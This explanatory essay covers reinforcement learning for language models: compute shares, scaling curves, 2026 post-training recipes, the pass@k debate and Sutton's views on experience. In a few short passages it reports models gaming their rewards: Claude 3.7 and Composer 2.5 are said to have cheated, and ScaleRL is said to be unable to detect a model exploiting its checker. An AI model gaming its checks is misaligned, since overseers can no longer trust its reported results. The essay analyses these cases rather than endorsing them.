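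The compute that developers spent on RL did not yet support this. According to figures in the RLHF Book, DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours for R1's RL and 2.8 million to pretrain its base model, so RL took about 5% of the total. In 2016, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had compared RL to the cherry on a cake, and a 5% share still roughly fits that comparison. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reports that labs generally spent little on RL relative to pretraining around the time of OpenAI's o3. A small share can still have a large effect, but it is hard to call such training full-scale.

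The amount of compute used for RL then grew. Ai2 trained Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model, with RL for about four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU hours. So within a year a non-profit was using nearly as many GPU hours for RL as DeepSeek had for R1, though the two may have used different chips. By 2026, researchers were using 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours for individual experiments on how RL scales.

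The most extreme figures come from Cursor. For Composer 1.5, it scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model, according to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, *Introducing Composer 1.5*. Digital Applied, a marketing blog, adds that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Creeta, citing a launch graphic, reports that about 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went into Cursor's own training. But that share includes further pretraining as well as RL, and the figures for both models are Cursor's own claims about its products. They make it plausible that RL can use more compute than pretraining, at least for a specialised coding model, but they are little help in estimating RL's share at OpenAI or Google.

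### What more RL buys

Developers also need to know whether the extra compute will pay off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues studied this in October 2025 in a paper known as ScaleRL, which Lambert discusses in Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025). They found that accuracy during an RL run follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the accuracy before RL, $C$ is the compute spent so far, $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches, and $B$ sets how steeply accuracy rises. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the model has made half of its eventual gain. If $B = 1$, it has made 80% of that gain at $4C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at $16C_{\text{mid}}$.

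Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first quarter of a run and used it to predict the rest. Engineers can therefore compare several versions of an algorithm on short runs and give the full budget to the one with the highest predicted ceiling. The starting model matters a great deal. A larger model in the study needed a sixth of the RL compute to surpass the final result of an 8-billion-parameter model.

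Accuracy levelled off in these runs, which is a real difference from RLHF, where engineers have to stop before quality falls. The curve also limits what practitioners can claim, because a given model and set of problems have a ceiling, and more RL only brings the model closer to it. Pretraining has no such bounded measure, and Lambert considers its scaling laws much deeper. The study used one collection of math problems, many of which he thought too easy for good models. It tested accuracy on held-back problems from the same collection, using the same kind of check, so it could not have detected a model that had learned to exploit the checker.

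### Post-training recipes in 2026

Developers can raise the ceiling by adding harder problems and more kinds of tasks, which makes the training recipes more complicated. Lambert and Timbers compared several of these recipes in the 2026 Interconnects review.

| Model | Developer | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | SFT on text, then joint RL on text and images, covering coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks |
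| GLM-5 | Z.ai | SFT, then RL for reasoning, RL for agentic tasks and general RL |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | RL on three specialist models, SFT on their outputs, then more RL |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | SFT, about six specialist teachers, then on-policy distillation |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | More than ten specialists, then on-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | SFT, then two rounds of on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers |

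Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 still build the final model mainly with RL. The last three models in the table get much of their ability from on-policy distillation, which trains one model to match several specialists. Each specialist has usually gone through SFT and RL in a single area, such as mathematics or coding. The final model, or student, then writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist:

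$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Developers turned to training specialist models as teachers for a single student because RL on mathematics, code and agentic tasks in one run eventually improves one ability at the expense of another. Separate teams can also train the specialists at the same time. But NVIDIA found that teachers from very different training pipelines did not combine well, and Timbers noticed that the student usually performed somewhat worse than its teachers.

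The student learns from its own attempts, as in RL, but its goal is to imitate another model, and no checker has to judge whether the answer is right. Timbers called the method "just RL" because an engineer can add it to an existing RL system with a few changes. The specialists had already searched for better solutions during their own RL training, so RL remains essential to these models even where the last stage is a form of imitation.

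Distillation also helps when a long answer gets only one reward. An attempt by Composer 2.5 can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one call to a nonexistent tool hardly affects the final score. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records the model's probabilities with the hint in place. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only, while ordinary RL continues on the whole attempt.

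Human preferences remain part of these recipes. Lambert writes that reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF, and Timbers pointed out that NVIDIA had kept a traditional RLHF stage for Nemotron 3 Super and reported large gains from it. He suspected that some labs had dropped such stages more because of fashion than because of careful experiments.

### Karpathy's later view

Karpathy's opinion of RL was still mixed after checkable rewards arrived. In 2025, he described reward functions as "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*. In the same post, he called RL a step up from SFT and expected its use to grow substantially.

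He told Patel that October that "reinforcement learning is terrible", but that all earlier methods were much worse because they only imitated people. He compared learning from one final score to "sucking supervision through a straw", because that score rewards every token of a successful attempt, including any wrong turns. Over many attempts, the rewards and penalties for a useless detour roughly cancel if it is as common in failures as in successes, so his objection is mainly about waste. He also granted that RL can discover solutions a person might never think of.

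In his December review of the year, he called RLVR the new major stage of training and credited it with most of the progress in capabilities during 2025. SFT and RLHF had been short stages, he wrote, whereas RLVR could run far longer because its rewards were objective and "non-gameable". It had "gobbled up the compute" that labs had meant for pretraining, so models stayed about the same size but went through much longer RL runs. The cheating by Claude 3.7 and Composer 2.5 shows that "non-gameable" is too strong.

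The review does not mention Karpathy's 2024 complaint that nobody had shown real RL on a language model in production, at scale and in an open domain. RLVR meets the first two conditions but only partly meets the third, because jokes and summaries still have no checker, and Karpathy observed that models improve most sharply near tasks that a program can verify. In another post, which Willison quotes, he contrasted OpenAI's free voice mode, which answered simple questions badly, with its best coding model, which could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base.

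## Whether the model explores and learns from experience

Finbarr Timbers counts training as "true" RL only if the agent has to explore, and he thinks RLHF fails that test. An agent learning an Atari game, by contrast, starts with no information about the game and has to discover how to play it. In a December 2024 conversation for Interconnects, he and Lambert discussed whether OpenAI's o1 met that standard. Lambert said that its reasoning looked like something exploring, but he wanted more open replications before calling it a breakthrough. Timbers replied, "It is exploration," because he thought the model was discovering knowledge beyond its dataset.

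Both were judging from outside OpenAI, but Lambert had seen something similar on a small scale. When his team left the RL stage of Tülu 3 running for days, the model began to stop and check its own work, while its scores outside mathematics got worse. A model might learn such a habit during RL, or it might already have it from pretraining and only use it more often after RL. Researchers have spent the two years since trying to tell these possibilities apart.

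### How pretraining helps and limits exploration

An agent pressing buttons at random will eventually score a point in many Atari games, but a model picking tokens at random would practically never write a correct proof, because the number of possible texts multiplies with every token. Pretraining makes sensible text likely, so some attempts succeed and RL has something to reinforce. Timbers thought language models might help with games like Dota and StarCraft for the same reason, since random moves there rarely lead to anything interesting.

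In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the head start from pretraining a "double-edged sword". Text very unlike what the pretrained model would write is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training favours familiar kinds of answer.

With a KL penalty, one can calculate the limit exactly. The policy that maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

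$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The numerator multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the denominator rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, all others earn 0, and $\beta = 0.25$. The multiplier for a correct answer is then $e^4$, or about 54.6. If the reference model is right 1% of the time, correct answers get a weight of 0.546 against 0.99 for the wrong ones, and their share rises to about 36%. If the correct answer's probability is one in a million, it rises only to about one in 18,000. If its probability is zero, it stays at zero whatever the reward.

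A weaker penalty allows much larger changes. With $\beta = 0.05$, the one-in-a-million answer would end up with a probability above 99%. Many RLVR runs weaken the penalty or drop it. Yue and colleagues trained without one. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used one in the first stage of RL on a trillion-parameter model, then removed it in the second so that the model could explore further.

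A language model never gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice sampling limits what it can learn. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per update, each update has less than a 0.1% chance of including a correct answer. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such groups form on exactly the problems the model most needs to learn. RL can overcome this limit only if practice on easier problems also improves the model's chances on harder ones.

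### What pass@k shows about the base model

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. At k = 1 it measures how reliable a model is, and at k in the hundreds it roughly measures how much the model can solve at all. RL can raise the first while lowering the second. Suppose that before RL a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. If RL raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

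Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. The RL-trained models led at small k, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 math problems and tested it on 821 others:

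| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

PPO and four other algorithms gave similar results. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 a lot. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of eight during training helped somewhat, but the base model still did better.

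Results on individual problems show the same pattern. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, a 7B base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions outperformed its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while a stronger teacher can add new ones. They also argue that the base model already contains the reasoning itself. Part of their evidence is the probability the base model assigned to the RL-trained model's answers, but they analyzed this for just two problems, far less data than they had for pass@k.

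Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a correct answer can be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model with 1,024 attempts has many chances to guess correctly. They counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, and had a smaller reasoning model judge each solution several times. The 32B base model caught up with its RL-trained version on ordinary pass@k, but the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every k on both the 2024 and 2025 contests under the stricter count. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model's training data predates the problems. However, RL still brought no improvement on Minerva.

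This weakens the case against RLVR in mathematics, though it depends on a judge model with only 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand for some of the hardest problems. The same argument cannot explain the results in programming, where Yue and colleagues found the same crossover, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions to the hardest AIME problems that their 7B base model had solved, and for five out of six they found at least one attempt with sound reasoning.

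Another possibility is that the training was too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments may have stayed within one field and stopped before real exploration could begin. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

### The dispute in 2026

Later experiments have reproduced the crossover. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, although on a test of 30 problems that drop would be only one problem.

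*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During RL, the model began to solve some of these, but it increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems that it could solve before. A flat or falling pass@256 therefore does not show that a model has learned nothing new.

In other experiments the gains outweighed the losses. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27B model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of the test problems before RL and 96.3% after it. It solved 33 problems that it hadn't solved before RL, and failed one that it had. It also did better with eight attempts after RL than with 256 before. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.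 Still, these gains are hard to describe as mere reweighting of answers the model would have produced anyway.

The effect of RL may depend on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. This pattern can't be a general rule, because *AuXSpec* also began with an SFT model.

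*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model could solve new problems by getting better at familiar steps. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently. It will complete the solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. The model has learned no new steps, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. On this account, much of the argument over whether RL sharpens old abilities or creates new ones depends on whether one looks at individual steps or complete solutions.

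Tang and colleagues report that RL first widened the range of problems their trillion-parameter model could solve and then, for a much longer period, made it more reliable within that range. Their account only partly fits Lambert's elicitation theory, though he expects the theory to fit the heaviest training less well. Most experiments on either side use models far smaller than the leading ones, so they provide little evidence about RL on the scale he has in mind.

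Cai and colleagues used a little imitation to get past groups in which every attempt failed. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit and trained it on a teacher's solutions. They then ran ordinary GRPO, which made use of the new material but relied on the teacher to supply it. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models.

### Agents that act over many turns

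Yue and colleagues suspected that single-turn training was part of the problem, since the model writes one answer and never sees the result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied models that act repeatedly and receive a response each time. Their tasks included programming, database queries and FrozenLake, a game in which the player must cross ice without falling into a hole. On these tasks, the RL-trained models stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew.

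The advantage shrank when the number of turns was tightly limited, and on some tasks the base model then did better. To find out why, the researchers put a 4B model and its RL-trained version in identical situations and sampled 16 actions from each. The trained model chose better actions in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations. But after the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose better actions in about two thirds of cases. When both versions continued from the same mistakes, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks and the base model 22.9%.

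RL had therefore mainly taught the model to recover from errors, which requires acting, seeing a result and changing course. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by learning from experience. Zhu and colleagues point out that it is also a risk where mistakes cannot be undone, because the trained model was often slightly worse at avoiding them.

*KARL* (2026), which trained agents to search for information, also found gains at every number of attempts, including on prompts the model had never solved. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that such training can create abilities but does not attribute them to RL alone, because the reward works together with search, interaction or new information, which change what the model can try. This is a fair point about causes, but RL agents in games have also always depended on their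 environment for new information.

### What Sutton means by experience

Sutton objects more to how a model learns than to what it can do once trained. In the interview with Patel, he described experience as what actually happens in an agent's life: "You do things, you see what happens". The agent receives a continuous stream of sensations and rewards, and it adjusts its actions to get more reward. Its knowledge is also about the stream, such as what will follow a certain action, so it can keep checking that knowledge against events.

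Sutton claimed that language models have no goal. Patel suggested next-token prediction as the goal, but Sutton replied that predicting tokens does not influence the tokens. He also rejected the common view that pretraining gives a model prior knowledge that RL can build on. He argued that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and that a system without a goal has no truth to test the guess against.

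RLVR answers much of this. A test suite defines success, and a coding agent sees the results of its own edits before it receives a reward. Sutton conceded that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he compared this to planning with known rules, and said that in the physical world an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions.

The agent he has in mind also has more parts than a typical RLVR model. Besides a policy, it has a perception component that works out its situation, a value function that predicts how well things will go, and a model of what its actions will bring about. The value function lets the agent learn before the final result is known. When a chess program takes a piece, its predicted chance of winning rises, which immediately reinforces the move. GRPO has no value function, so the model learns only after the final score is in.

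Richard Sutton's most lasting objection is that no training phase can prepare an agent for everything. He and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation, an idea they call the big world hypothesis. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning things about particular colleagues and clients that nobody could have put into a dataset beforehand.

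### Patel's reply

Patel, who notes that he is an interviewer and not an AI researcher, has given one of the fuller replies. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, October 2025), he argued that imitation is continuous with RL. He compared predicting a token to a very short episode in which the model makes a guess and receives a reward for how good it was. This stretches the idea of RL a long way, because during pretraining the next token comes from the dataset whatever the model guesses, which was Sutton's point about influence.

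His practical argument is better. RL on pretrained models had already produced systems that solved unseen olympiad problems and built working applications, and nobody knew how to train such a system from scratch. He compared pretraining data to fossil fuels, which are finite but allowed people to build what came next. If pretraining helps RL get started, he cares little whether the result is called a model of the world or only a model of people.

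Patel conceded much of the rest, including that people build the environments used for RLVR and choose the skills the model practises there. Patel also conceded that a model learns very little from each attempt, about one bit from an outcome that may follow tens of thousands of tokens. One bit is the maximum average for a pass-or-fail reward, reached when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits. Patel expects language models to reach human-level intelligence first, but thinks their successors will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

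### Long tasks and learning after release

Lambert had written about these questions in June 2025, three months before Sutton's interview. In his Interconnects post *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, he distinguished three things that people tend to confuse: more RL of the current kind, RL on tasks that take hours or days to produce a result, and continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights while people use it. He was confident only about the first.

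At the time, models wrote 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer during RL, and people were discussing tasks that would need 1 million to 100 million. Lambert was slightly pessimistic about training on these longer tasks. RL usually requires many attempts at similar problems, which is difficult if each attempt involves a long experiment, and a single reward at the end gives the optimiser more room to exploit flaws that are hard to detect. He suspected that products such as OpenAI's Deep Research had learned the separate skills through RL and combined them only in use. Cursor has since trained Composer 2.5 on very long attempts, but it supplemented the final reward with its inserted hints.

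Lambert thought continual learning would take an unexpected scientific breakthrough, and he called attempts to predict or build it on top of current language models a "dice roll". Sutton and Javed agree that the obstacle is scientific. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about their new company, Oak Lab, they explain that updating a whole network on one new example damages what it has already learned. But Sutton considers this problem "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change, and regularly add new units with random weights to maintain variety in the network. Javed thinks a model would have to train with these methods from the start, so developers could not simply add them to an existing language model.

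Sutton was milder about pretraining than he had been with Patel, saying that prior knowledge and learning should be friends. Javed didn't object to any amount of pretraining or post-training, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Most models don't. A chatbot can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but its weights stay the same.

Javed named two partial exceptions, Cursor's Tab autocomplete model and Composer. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many Tab users and then updates the model on the whole batch. He believed Composer was being updated too. He accepts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient. The large batch protects the model's existing knowledge, but the update reflects what thousands of people want, whereas Javed would like to teach his own copy something specific.

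Lambert is not sure that people should want models that learn continually from their users. Recommendation feeds such as TikTok's already do this, and he fears what a company could do with a much stronger optimiser that learns from private conversations. He would rather have models that remember past chats without changing their weights, or models that learn on a person's own computer. The second option is close to the personal copy that Javed wants.
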